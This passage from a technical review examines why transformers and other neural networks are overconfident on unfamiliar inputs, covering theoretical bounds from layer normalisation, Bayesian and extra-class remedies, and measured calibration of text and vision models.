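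How far an input falls below this ceiling depends on the direction of $\phi$. If the direction is random, the gap is typically about 0.5 and the confidence about 62 per cent. Features need to lean only slightly towards one class for 95 per cent confidence, because the cosine of the angle between $\phi$ and $w_i - w_k$ need only be 0.21, an angle of 78 degrees.

Training can also raise the maximum confidence a transformer can reach. *Mitigating Transformer Overconfidence via Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) attributes overconfidence in transformers partly to the training loss, which falls as the network's outputs grow and the softmax confidence rises. Layer normalisation stops the feature vector from growing, but training can still increase the head's weights.

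A model can vary its confidence between inputs even when normalisation fixes the length of its final vector. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found "entropy neurons" that lower confidence in models of up to 7 billion parameters. These neurons add to the vector in directions that the output matrix ignores. The addition has little direct effect on the logits, but it makes the vector longer, so the final normalisation shrinks the part that the output matrix does use. In effect, the model has learned a temperature that varies with the input. For example, if the useful part has length 3 and the ignored part grows from 4 to 9.5, the useful share of the total length falls from 0.6 to 0.3 and every logit gap is halved.

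*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that such units stopped working in GPT-2 models after layer normalisation was removed, and that ECE rose to 3.4 percentage points. The paper gives the starting value as 0.19 points, but with an interval of 1.8 to 2.0, so it was probably 1.9. The increase is modest and was measured on ordinary text, so it doesn't show how these models behave far from their training data.

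Natural unfamiliar inputs may not behave like inputs far along a ray. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, trained image and text models and tested them on increasingly unfamiliar data. They measured unfamiliarity by how well a simple classifier could tell the test data from the training data. As unfamiliarity rose, predictions moved towards the best constant guess, which for a classifier is the frequency of each class in the training data. Later-layer features grow without limit along a ray, but in the image networks they examined, these features became smaller on unfamiliar inputs and the network's constant terms came to dominate.

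This doesn't contradict Hein and colleagues, because the supporting theory in Kang and colleagues' paper assumes inputs of length at most 1, and they found exceptions to the trend, including adversarial inputs. The trend held for DistilBERT, a small pretrained text transformer, on product reviews, but a final layer normalisation prevents features from shrinking before they reach the head. Such a model can lower its confidence only by changing the direction of the features, and nothing in the architecture guarantees that it will.

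### A theorem about trained networks

The bounds above depend on the weights, so training could in principle make them useless. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne look for a bound that takes training into account. They study infinitely wide networks that start from random weights and minimise squared error by gradient descent. The output at a new input $x$, averaged over the random starts, then has an exact formula:

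$$\mathbb{E}[f(x)] = \Theta(x, X)\,\Theta(X, X)^{-1}\,Y$$

$X$ and $Y$ are the training inputs and targets. The neural tangent kernel $\Theta$ measures how much a training step on one input changes the output at another. The prediction is a weighted sum of kernel values between $x$ and the training inputs, so it can grow without limit only if the kernel does.

Without layer normalisation, the kernel $\Theta(x, x)$ grows with the size of $x$, so the expected output can be unbounded. With at least one layer normalisation anywhere in a fully connected network, $\Theta(x, x)$ never exceeds a constant $C$. The expected output then has a finite bound for every training set and every $x$.

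The bound as printed can't be quite right, because it grows with the square root of the largest target, while the formula above shows that doubling every target doubles the output. A standard inequality for kernels gives

$$|\mathbb{E}[f(x)]| \;\le\; \max_i |y_i|\,\sqrt{\frac{C\,n}{\lambda_{\min}}}$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples and $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $\Theta(X, X)$. The conclusion that the output stays finite is unaffected.

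They also prove that the architecture alone can't supply such a guarantee. Even with layer normalisation, some of the weights that minimise the training loss give arbitrarily large outputs. Any single network with normalised features before its head has bounded outputs, but the architecture doesn't keep that bound small. The theorem's guarantee relies on gradient descent selecting weights that fit the data without producing such large outputs.

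In experiments with real networks, they fitted sine, linear and quadratic curves using two hidden layers of 128 ReLU units. Outside the training range, the plain networks' predictions continued in a straight line from the edge of the range, while those of networks with one layer normalisation soon levelled off. The position of the layer normalisation made little difference. They also trained networks to predict a structural property of small proteins and tested them on larger ones. On the larger proteins, the share of variance explained was 0.50 with layer normalisation and 0.31 without it. On small proteins, it was 0.59–0.60 with layer normalisation and 0.58 without it.

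This theorem describes an average over random initialisations of an infinitely wide network, whereas a fine-tuned language model is one finite network that starts from pretrained weights. The extension to GELU is solid, but the extension to architectures with attention requires the network to begin with a linear layer followed by layer normalisation. A pre-norm vision transformer doesn't meet that condition, because its residual connection carries the unnormalised patch vector past the first normalisation. The original text transformers come closer, since they normalise straight after the embedding layer, as *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020) describes. But their input is text, which can't be scaled along a ray.

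The loss function is probably the most serious restriction. Under squared error, the network is trained to match finite targets, and the bound depends on their size. Classifiers usually minimise negative log-likelihood, which sets no target for a logit. Once every training example is on the right side of the boundary, larger logits always lower the loss, so training has no finite end point unless something such as a penalty on large weights stops it. The theorem supports the view that layer normalisation prevents explosive outputs, but it is no reason to expect low confidence from a transformer classifier.

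### What remains of the Gaussian remedy

The remedy of Kristiadi and colleagues works far from the training data only because the variance of the logit keeps growing as the input moves away. In the last-layer version, this variance is $\phi^{\top}\Sigma\phi$, where $\phi$ is the vector of features fed to the last layer and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of that layer's weights. If $\phi$ always has length $\sqrt{d}$, the variance stays between $d$ times the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$ and $d$ times the largest, however far the input is from the data.

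Suppose first that the variance is the same in every direction, so that $\Sigma = s^2 I$. Then every input has the same logit variance, $s^2 d$, and the remedy divides every logit by the same number:

$$z = \frac{\mu^{\top}\phi}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{\pi}{8}\,s^2 d}}$$

With $s^2 = 0.01$ and $d = 768$, the variance is 7.68 and the divisor is 2.004. This is the same as temperature scaling with $T = 2.004$, except that the user sets the divisor by choosing a prior variance instead of fitting it to held-out examples.

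The upper bound that Kristiadi and colleagues proved still applies to transformers, because the last-layer version holds for any features. But it allows very high confidence. In the earlier example, with a weight difference of length 0.5, the largest possible gap falls from 13.9 to 6.9, and the highest possible confidence from 99.9999 to 99.9 per cent.

The Laplace approximation assigns a small variance to directions in which the training features provide plenty of information and leaves the other directions near the prior variance. An input whose features point partly in the poorly covered directions therefore gets a larger divisor, whereas temperature scaling uses the same divisor for every input.

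For example, suppose the variance is 0.001 in familiar directions and 0.05 in unfamiliar ones, again with $d = 768$. The divisor then ranges from 1.14 for wholly familiar features to 4.01 for wholly unfamiliar ones. Suppose also that the head's weights are zero in the unfamiliar directions. Plain gradient descent on fixed features produces such weights if the head starts at zero, as it does in the models of Dosovitskiy and colleagues, because each step adds a combination of training features to the weights.

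| Features of the input | Logit | Point estimate | Temperature scaling, $T = 1.14$ | Last-layer Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wholly familiar directions | 4.00 | 98.2% | 97.1% | 97.1% |
| Half familiar, half unfamiliar (by squared length) | 2.83 | 94.4% | 92.3% | 72.3% |
| Wholly unfamiliar directions | 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The Laplace approximation makes a difference only in the middle row. An input with no familiar features has a logit of zero, so the point estimate's prediction is already uncertain. When an input shares some features with the training data, those features produce a confident prediction, and the Laplace approximation reduces that confidence because of the unfamiliar ones. It can also change which of two inputs ranks as more certain, which temperature scaling can't do with two classes.

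The remedy therefore helps only if the features separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, and how much it helps also depends on the fine-tuning data. A large fine-tuning set may provide information about all 768 directions, in which case the variance is small everywhere and the remedy has little effect. The numbers in the table were chosen to show a clear effect, and only comparisons on real features can show whether the variances differ this much.

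Extending the Gaussian to earlier layers doesn't restore unlimited growth in uncertainty. A Bayesian adapter on the queries or values of a pre-norm transformer also receives normalised inputs, so the logit's sensitivity to the adapter's weights is bounded. A Gaussian-process head with a distance-based kernel may still reach its maximum uncertainty if the kernel falls off quickly, because two normalised vectors can be up to $2\sqrt{d}$, or about 55, apart.

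### An extra class for unfamiliar inputs

Rashid and colleagues keep a point estimate and add a class that stands for "none of the above". Its logit depends on the squares of the features:

$$z_{K+1} = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \omega_i\,\phi_i^2 + b, \qquad \omega_i > 0$$

If the features grow along a ray, their squares grow faster, so the extra class overtakes the others. Rashid and colleagues prove that no original class can then approach a probability of 1, whatever the features are. The stronger result that the extra class is more probable than any original class far from the data requires ReLU features.

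On a transformer, the weaker guarantee holds but adds nothing, because layer normalisation already rules out certainty. The mechanism behind the guarantee also stops working. The squared entries of a normalised vector sum to $d$, so if all the weights $\omega_i$ are equal, the extra logit is $\omega d + b$ for every input. If the weights are unequal, the logit can vary, but only because the model has learned which features are typical of unfamiliar inputs. Rashid and colleagues train the extra class on 300,000 unrelated images to teach it this.

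Their experiments suggest that, on realistic inputs, those images matter more than the squares. They report the share of unfamiliar images that a classifier accepts when its threshold accepts 95 per cent of familiar ones. For a CIFAR-10 network and noise multiplied by 10,000, the share was 100 per cent with ordinary training, 20 per cent with a plain extra class and zero with the squared version. On standard sets of unfamiliar images, the shares were 51.1, 5.7 and 6.0 per cent, in the same order, so the plain extra class did just as well as the squared version.

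Rashid and colleagues tested the method only on small convolutional networks and left language models for future work. Anyone applying it to a transformer would first need a collection of unfamiliar inputs to train on, and the proof would not cover inputs unlike those in the collection.

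## Measured confidence of pretrained text models on unfamiliar input

With layer normalisation, a pretrained transformer can be anywhere from completely uncertain to almost certain on unfamiliar text, so only measurement can show how confident it is. The results vary widely. One fine-tuned model became much less confident on a harder, unfamiliar dataset, while another was almost certain of its predictions on Wikipedia passages unrelated to its task. Much of the overconfidence seems to arise during fine-tuning. Some of the text treated as unfamiliar was probably in the pretraining data.

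### BERT against older models

*Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared BERT, an early pretrained text transformer, and several related models with older ones. The older models were bag-of-words classifiers, which ignore word order, and models that combine ready-made word vectors by averaging them or with a convolutional or recurrent network.

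The first tests used seven datasets to measure how well accuracy holds up when genre, topic or style changes. The transformers generally lost less accuracy than the other models. On a task that asks how similar two sentences are, models trained on image captions were tested on video captions. The correlation with human ratings fell from 0.80 to 0.43 for a recurrent network, but stayed at 0.94 for RoBERTa, a version of BERT pretrained on more text.

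They then trained each model to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and tested whether its confidence could distinguish reviews from five other kinds of text, including newsgroup posts and image captions. In the table, the false-alarm rate is the share of reviews wrongly flagged at a threshold that catches 95 per cent of the unfamiliar texts.

| Model | AUROC, newsgroup posts | AUROC, average of five sources | False-alarm rate, average |
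|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 0.17 | 0.54 | 88% |
| Recurrent network (word2vec vectors) | 0.44 | 0.49 | 92% |
| Convolutional network (GloVe vectors) | 0.64 | 0.73 | 63% |
| BERT Base | 0.83 | 0.88 | 33% |
| BERT Large | 0.87 | 0.88 | 31% |
| RoBERTa Large | 0.90 | 0.89 | 43% |

The bag-of-words model was usually more confident about a newsgroup post than about a film review (AUROC 0.17). The transformers ranked the texts far better, but using RoBERTa's confidence to catch nearly all the unfamiliar texts would still wrongly flag 43 per cent of the film reviews.

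A larger model didn't help much. BERT Large detected unfamiliar text about as well as BERT Base, and its accuracy fell slightly more when the researchers trained it on short professional reviews and tested it on long amateur ones (5.3 points, compared with 4.4). RoBERTa lost only 2.8 points, which led Hendrycks and colleagues to suggest that more varied pretraining data matters more than model size. The quantity of text can't fully explain BERT's advantage over models that use GloVe word vectors, since those vectors were trained on about 840 billion tokens and BERT on about 3 billion.

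### What a ranking leaves open

A high AUROC doesn't rule out high confidence on unfamiliar inputs, as in the example of the dog-breed classifier and the lorries. RoBERTa could have scored 0.89 with almost any level of confidence on those inputs.

A classifier that labels text as positive or negative should be 50 per cent confident about a sentence that expresses no sentiment, such as "The committee meets on Tuesday". Hendrycks and colleagues plotted RoBERTa's confidence on film reviews and on sentences from a translation dataset, and the two distributions overlapped. Their results show that pretrained transformers are better than older models at giving unfamiliar texts lower confidence than familiar ones. But they didn't report average confidence on the unfamiliar texts, so the results don't show whether pretrained transformers are less overconfident about them.

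### Unfamiliar text with right answers

When unfamiliar examples have right answers, researchers can compare a model's confidence directly with its accuracy. *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers* (Desai and Durrett, 2020) makes this comparison for BERT and RoBERTa, each with 110 million parameters, and for two recurrent models without transformer pretraining, DA (382,000 parameters) and ESIM (4 million).

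They trained each model on one dataset and tested it on held-out examples from that dataset and on a second dataset for the same task. The tasks were to judge whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI, then MNLI), whether two texts mean the same thing (questions from Quora, then tweets), and which of four endings best continues a description (SWAG, then HellaSWAG). The table gives ECE in percentage points, before any recalibration, with the familiar dataset first in each pair.

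| Model | SNLI | MNLI | Quora | Tweets | SWAG | HellaSWAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 1.0 | 8.8 | 3.4 | 9.8 | 6.0 | 40.4 |
| ESIM | 1.3 | 12.8 | 3.7 | 8.4 | 7.0 | 19.6 |
| BERT | 2.5 | 7.0 | 2.7 | 8.5 | 2.5 | 12.6 |
| RoBERTa | 1.9 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 9.6 | 1.8 | 11.9 |

Calibration got worse on unfamiliar data for every model. The pretrained models were better calibrated than the others on MNLI and HellaSWAG, but no better than ESIM on tweets.

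The figures also put limits on the models' average confidence, which can't differ from accuracy by more than the ECE because ECE averages the absolute gaps between the two. RoBERTa was right on 82.5 per cent of SWAG questions, so its average confidence there was at least 80.7 per cent. On HellaSWAG it was right on 41.7 per cent, so its average confidence was at most 53.6 per cent. Its confidence therefore fell by at least 27 points on the unfamiliar questions, though probably not by enough to match the 41-point fall in accuracy.

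HellaSWAG is also difficult by design, because its examples exploit statistical biases in pretrained models. Its results therefore reflect difficulty as well as distance from the training data.

### Is pretraining responsible?

BERT differs from ESIM in its architecture and pretraining, and it is about 27 times larger. Any of these differences could explain why it was better calibrated. *Uncertainty Quantification with Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) compares many existing models, but its researchers could not afford to pretrain new ones with other combinations of data and tasks.

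A cleaner test is to train the same architecture twice, once from pretrained weights and once from random ones. Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2022) did this with T5, a transformer that outputs text, in *A Close Look into the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models*. Pretraining made the model more confident in its wrong answers on every dataset they tested. It lowered ECE on datasets where it raised accuracy more than confidence, and increased ECE where accuracy had little room to improve.

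A perfectly calibrated model can still be highly confident in its wrong answers. If it gives every answer 90 per cent confidence and is right 90 per cent of the time, its average confidence in its wrong answers is 90 per cent. If its confidence and accuracy are both 60 per cent, that average is 60 per cent. Higher accuracy could therefore explain part of the increase that Chen and colleagues found. They also made this comparison on test data similar to the fine-tuning data, so it doesn't show how pretraining affects confidence on unfamiliar text.

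A separate experiment tested a pretrained T5 on unfamiliar text after fine-tuning it on MNLI. The test sets were HANS, which contains sentence pairs designed to mislead models that rely on word overlap, and ANLI, which people wrote to fool language models.

| Test data | Accuracy | Average confidence | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 86.5% | 94.9% | 84.1% |
| HANS | 55.1% | 92.4% | 90.3% |
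| ANLI | 31.3% | 85.6% | 86.4% |

On ANLI, which has three answer options, the model was slightly less accurate than random guessing but 86 per cent confident. It was no more confident when right than when wrong. In all three rows the reported ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy, so the model wasn't underconfident at any confidence level.

Much of the contrast with RoBERTa on HellaSWAG may come from the tests, since HANS and ANLI target errors that models make confidently. The length of fine-tuning may also matter. Chen and colleagues found that accuracy levelled off while confidence kept rising, so researchers who fine-tune the same model for different lengths can reach different conclusions about its calibration.

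A model that is well calibrated on familiar data can still be overconfident on unfamiliar input. *The Reliability Paradox* (2024) reports that fine-tuned language models that appear well calibrated often rely more on shortcuts, such as keywords that happen to go with a label. A model that uses a shortcut can be well calibrated on test data that contain the same pattern and still fail on data that don't.

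### How fine-tuning changes the features

The features of a pretrained model can reveal unfamiliar text even if its confidence doesn't. Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, measured how far the features of a text lie from those of familiar texts. One of their scores is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

$$D(x) = \min_{c}\;(h(x) - m_c)^{\top} S^{-1} (h(x) - m_c)$$

Here $h(x)$ is the feature vector of text $x$, $m_c$ is the average feature vector of class $c$, and $S$ is the covariance of the features of familiar texts. A displacement of a given size counts more in directions where familiar texts vary little. Similarly, the variance in the last-layer Laplace approximation grows when features point in directions that the training data hardly cover.

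Distances computed from RoBERTa's pretrained features perfectly separated newsgroup posts, the familiar text, from sentence pairs in a reasoning dataset (RTE), the unfamiliar text. After the model was fine-tuned to recognise newsgroup topics, a threshold that accepted 95 per cent of the posts as familiar also accepted at least 24.8 per cent of the sentence pairs, whichever training objective was used. With long film reviews as the familiar text and short ones as the unfamiliar text, a threshold set the same way accepted 0.4 per cent of the short reviews before ordinary fine-tuning and 61.8 per cent after it.

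Uppaal and colleagues attribute this to how the features cluster. Before fine-tuning, each source of text forms one tight cluster. The average features of two newsgroup topics were typically only 1.5 degrees apart, so the model hardly separated the topics, but other kinds of text lay elsewhere. Fine-tuning splits the cluster into one per topic, about 91 degrees apart after a single pass through the data. An unfamiliar text then tends to fall between the topics it most resembles, where it is harder to tell from a familiar one.

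The same explanation predicts that pretrained features will do badly when the unfamiliar text comes from the same source as the familiar text. To test this, Uppaal and colleagues divided news items by category and treated some categories as unfamiliar. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance was 0.55 before fine-tuning, barely better than guessing, and 0.88 after it. Fine-tuning had taught the model to distinguish categories that its pretrained features did not clearly separate.

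So neither version is best for every purpose. The pretrained model can detect a change of source but can't classify. With an untrained output head, its accuracy on the newsgroup topics was 5 per cent, the same as random guessing. Training only the head raised accuracy to 61 per cent, while training the whole network raised it to 86 per cent.

A remedy that computes uncertainty from fine-tuned features, such as a Gaussian-process head or a last-layer Laplace approximation, may miss differences that were clear before fine-tuning. Detecting an unfamiliar text also doesn't lower the classifier's confidence in its answer. After fine-tuning, the distances consistently detected unfamiliar text better than the model's confidence did, so the model's features contained information that its confidence did not reflect.

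The perfect scores are also weak evidence that the detector can tell whether the classifier's answers are reliable. Newsgroup posts and reasoning exercises differ in length, format and style, so a detector can separate them by those differences alone.

### Near-certainty about Wikipedia text

He, Chen and Zhu (2023), in *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models*, tracked RoBERTa's confidence through fine-tuning. They first tested the pretrained model on its pretraining task, filling in masked words. With 15 per cent of the words masked, its expected calibration error (ECE) on seven datasets was between 2.7 and 7.5 points. With half the words masked, far more than in pretraining, the ECE rose only slightly, to between 4.3 and 10.1 points.

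They then fine-tuned RoBERTa to judge whether two Quora questions are duplicates, and measured its confidence on Wikipedia articles from WikiText-103. Its average confidence on the articles was higher than on Quora questions throughout training, and reached nearly 100 per cent after three passes through the training data. Using confidence to judge familiarity would therefore probably rank the articles as more familiar than the Quora questions. RoBERTa has layer normalisation, but this didn't prevent near-certainty on ordinary English prose.

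RoBERTa's pretraining data included WikiText-103, so the articles were close to the pretraining data, though far from the fine-tuning data. A lack of training on such text therefore can't explain the model's near-certainty. The example is less clear-cut than a dog-breed classifier's answer about a lorry, because "not duplicates" is arguably true of a passage that contains no pair of questions. High confidence in that label would be a smaller fault than high confidence in "duplicates".

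He and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to forgetting. Fine-tuning favors features that separate the task's classes and does nothing to preserve other features, so texts from different sources become harder to tell apart. Their evidence for this step is a set of two-dimensional maps of the features, which can distort distances, but the measurements by Uppaal and colleagues also support it.

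If forgetting is the cause, fine-tuning that preserves more of the pretrained model should improve calibration. He et al. tried several ways of doing this, including low-rank adapters, which freeze the pretrained weights, and joint training. Joint training continued the masked-word task on Wikipedia text during fine-tuning and penalised word predictions that differed from the original model's. The table gives the ECE on unfamiliar data, in percentage points.

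| Method | MNLI | Tweets | HellaSWAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.1 | 10.1 | 8.8 |
| Low-rank adapter (LoRA) | 1.7 | 8.6 | 4.4 |
| Joint training with Wikipedia text | 1.2 | 1.3 | 5.2 |

Both methods helped on all three datasets, which supports the explanation. But the adapter raised the ECE on the familiar SWAG questions from 1.4 to 5.1 points and cut accuracy on Quora questions from 91.3 to 88.5 per cent. Another kind of adapter, which inserts small extra layers, worsened calibration on HellaSWAG. Freezing the pretrained weights therefore isn't a reliable remedy by itself.

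Joint training also greatly reduced the excess confidence on WikiText-103, but that test is flawed because the extra Wikipedia text used in training came from the same collection, which was supposed to be unfamiliar. The improvement on tweets doesn't have this problem.

Another version of joint training used the task's own text instead of Wikipedia. The model's features clearly separated the unfamiliar Wikipedia articles from the other texts, but its output probabilities on the articles remained overconfident and were less reasonable than those of the version trained with Wikipedia.

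### Generative models before and after post-training

Large language models now usually answer in free text, so the probability of a single label no longer captures their confidence. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) instead sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers to a question about France's capital mean "Paris", the confidence is 70 per cent.

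They made over 650 such evaluations on models from several families, with 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters, using two sets of maths problems and two of factual questions. Base models, which have had only pretraining, were nearly always well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. This was true even of models with fewer than a billion parameters, and higher accuracy didn't go with better calibration. Models that had also had post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions, were often overconfident.

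#### Why pretraining should produce calibration

Suppose a model gives its preferred answer 70 per cent on a set of questions with two possible answers, but is right on only 60 per cent of them. Its average NLL is

$$-0.6\ln 0.7 - 0.4\ln 0.3 \approx 0.696$$

Lowering the model's confidence to 60 per cent would reduce its loss to 0.673. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in their sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce its loss. They assume that pretraining makes any such adjustment that is easy for the model to learn.

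For free text, the adjustment has to begin with the first token. A model can raise or lower the chance of answering "Paris" only if it can estimate that chance before it starts writing. This should be possible for a simple factual question but much harder for a maths problem that the model works through step by step. Base models did become poorly calibrated on maths when they reasoned before answering.

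The theory predicts calibration only on data like the model's training data. Nakkiran and colleagues consider calibration plausible when the test set makes up a reasonably large part of the pretraining distribution. School maths and trivia may well meet that condition, but text far from anything in pretraining does not, so these results don't show that models are calibrated on such text. The experiments also used only questions that had a right answer.

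The theory is consistent with the overconfidence of the T5 and RoBERTa classifiers, even though ordinary fine-tuning also minimises NLL, because the calibration result is about loss on new data. Fine-tuning often passes over a small labelled dataset several times, so the training loss can keep falling while the loss on new examples rises.

#### Which stage does the damage?

Nakkiran and colleagues tested three versions of Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters: the base model, a version fine-tuned on example responses, and a fine-tuned version that also went through direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two responses. The third version was less well calibrated than the other two. Only its last training stage used a loss that doesn't reward accurate probabilities. Architecture and size can't explain the difference, because all three versions share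 them.

However, *BaseCal* (2026) and *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) both cite evidence that instruction tuning, which fine-tunes a model on example responses, can harm calibration. The second paper also mentions synthetic training data as a cause. One comparison within the Mistral family isn't enough to determine whether such fine-tuning helps or harms calibration.

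Post-training can also make a model more sensitive to wording. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compares the base and chat versions of Llama 2 on paraphrases of the same questions. Wording accounted for a larger share of the variation in the chat model's answers than in the base model's. The base model was already well calibrated on individual paraphrases, so averaging over several of them brought little improvement.

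Base models are not calibrated in every setting, however. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports an ECE above 30 points for every base model tested on mathematical reasoning, mostly from overconfidence. Reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers made the overconfidence worse. Nakkiran and colleagues also found poor calibration when base models reasoned through maths problems, but their models were underconfident. They measured confidence as the most common answer's share of 50 samples, and on school maths that answer was nearly always right even when its share was modest. The way a study defines confidence therefore seems able to affect whether a model counts as overconfident or underconfident.

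Long generated texts are another exception. As a base model writes, more and more of its input is its own earlier output, which may drift away from the human text it learned from. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* compares the entropy of the model's predictions as it writes with its average loss on human text. The two would match in a calibrated model, but the entropy was much higher and the gap grew with length, so the models became too uncertain. Calibration improved very slowly with model size. With the scaling exponent of −0.10 that the paper discusses, cutting the error to a tenth would take ten billion times as much training data.

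#### What is known about current models

Most of these measurements use open models, whose probabilities researchers can inspect. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the technical reports and model cards for nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. None of these documents reported calibration, although OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 did.

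They also point out that users usually see only the text and so depend on the confidence a model expresses in words, which can differ from its internal probabilities. In instruction-tuned models, this stated confidence is sometimes better calibrated than the probabilities, and a remedy that corrects only the probabilities would not necessarily change it.

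## Measured confidence of pretrained vision models on unfamiliar input

Pretrained vision transformers distinguish unfamiliar photographs from familiar ones much better than earlier image networks did, but part of the gain comes from "unfamiliar" classes that were in the pretraining data. Their confidence can be low without any remedy on blank and noisy images, which are the nearest practical equivalent of inputs far from the training data. Their calibration on damaged photographs varies, and seems to depend more on the training method than on the amount of pretraining data.

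### Ten new classes and a hundred familiar ones

The photograph collections CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 share no classes. Some of their classes are similar, such as "bus" in CIFAR-100 and "automobile" in CIFAR-10, so a network trained on CIFAR-100 has trouble recognising CIFAR-10 images as unfamiliar. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) put the best earlier AUROC on this test at about 0.85. They reached 0.96 with vision transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a collection of about 14 million labelled photographs in 21,000 classes.

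They fine-tuned all the weights of each model on CIFAR-100, then ranked the test images by confidence and by Mahalanobis distance in feature space, which Uppaal and colleagues also used for text.

| Model (all pretrained on ImageNet-21k) | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | AUROC, confidence | AUROC, Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, small (BiT R50x1) | 87.0% | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Convolutional network, large (BiT R101x3) | 91.6% | 0.84 | 0.90 |
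| MLP-Mixer (no convolution or attention) | 90.4% | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B/16) | 91.0% | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Vision transformer with convolutional first stage | 91.7% | 0.92 | 0.96 |

Pretraining alone can't explain the improvement. The larger convolutional network had the same pretraining data and about the same accuracy as the transformers, but its confidence ranked the images no better than the earlier record. Fort and colleagues also sorted the images by hand and scored 0.96, though they only had to remember the ten CIFAR-10 classes.

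An AUROC of 0.92 still leaves many mistakes. For the last model in the table, a confidence threshold that catches 95 per cent of the CIFAR-10 images also rejects 38 per cent of the familiar images. Using the Mahalanobis distance instead reduces this to 19 per cent. Some of the errors come from mislabelled images. The CIFAR-10 images scored as most familiar included a fox labelled "cat" and a kangaroo labelled "deer".

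Here, the classes were already distinct in the pretrained transformer's features, but the Mahalanobis distance clearly marked the unfamiliar ones only after fine-tuning. Uppaal and colleagues found the same with news categories, where familiar and unfamiliar texts also came from one source.

Fort and colleagues then trained a linear classifier on the transformer's features to recognise the hundred familiar classes and the ten unfamiliar ones, using a few labelled images from each unfamiliar class. They used the total probability of the familiar classes as the score. The AUROC rose to 0.987 with one image per unfamiliar class and to 0.995 with ten images per class. But the unfamiliar test images came from the same ten classes, which the classifier had learned to recognise, so the result is little evidence of how well it would detect a class that nobody anticipated.

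The ranking is also fragile. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) reports that a small, deliberately chosen change to a CIFAR-10 image's pixels lowered its outlier score from about 2,800 to about 600, well inside the range for familiar images.

All these figures are rankings, and Fort and colleagues did not report the transformer's average confidence on CIFAR-10 images.

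### Did pretraining already cover the unfamiliar classes?

ImageNet-21k contains many kinds of dog, ship and lorry, so the CIFAR-10 classes were new only relative to the fine-tuning data. The transformer may have rejected them so well because it had already learned to recognise them.

In *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?*, Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested whether overlap between the pretraining data and unfamiliar images makes those images easier to detect. They took three small vision transformers pretrained on ImageNet-1K, a subset of ImageNet with 1,000 classes, and trained only a new output head on CIFAR-100. One transformer had been pretrained with class labels, and the other two on images alone, using the iBOT and DINO methods. The researchers then ranked images by confidence, using two sets of unfamiliar images: scenes from the LSUN collection,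 which look unlike the pretraining data, and new photographs from 30 of the ImageNet classes.

| Pretraining | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | AUROC, LSUN scenes | AUROC, ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| With labels | 75.7% | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Without labels (iBOT) | 78.5% | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Without labels (DINO) | 76.5% | 0.78 | 0.57 |

For the model pretrained with labels, overlap was associated with better detection, as the objection predicts. The other two models detected the overlapping classes barely better than chance, even though they were slightly more accurate on CIFAR-100. Miyai and colleagues attribute this to how the features cluster. Training with labels pulls the images of each class together, and these clusters usually fall outside the regions that the new head assigns to familiar classes. Training without labels leaves the images of a class more scattered, so some fall inside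 those regions.

The two sets of unfamiliar images also differ in resolution. The LSUN scenes were low-resolution, like the CIFAR images, but the ImageNet photographs were not. This may explain some of the gain in the first row, but it can't easily explain the results in the other two, since sharper images should have been easier to tell from CIFAR-100.

The results of Fort and colleagues support the same conclusion. A transformer pretrained on ImageNet without labels reached an AUROC of 0.81 when its confidence was used to distinguish unfamiliar images from familiar ones. A transformer pretrained with labels, which was about equally accurate, reached 0.89.

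A more direct control is to compare classes that the pretraining labels covered with classes they didn't. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, made this comparison for models that classify photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes. They found that many supposedly unfamiliar test images contain an object from one of those classes, including more than half of the images they inspected in two popular test collections, Places and Species. In one example, a transformer recognised the oranges behind a flying fox, and the usual scoring would count its justified confidence as an error. They therefore built a new collection, NINCO, by checking 5,879 images in 64 classes one at a time.

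The table gives the share of unfamiliar images, averaged over classes, that a model accepts when its confidence threshold is set to accept 95 per cent of familiar ones. The last row is calculated from their results for seven models tested both with and without pretraining on ImageNet-21k.

| | Classes absent from ImageNet-21k | Classes present in ImageNet-21k |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, trained on ImageNet-1K only | 70.0% | 69.4% |
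| Vision transformer, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | 56.5% | 51.1% |
| Average improvement over seven models | 7.1 points | 13.9 points |

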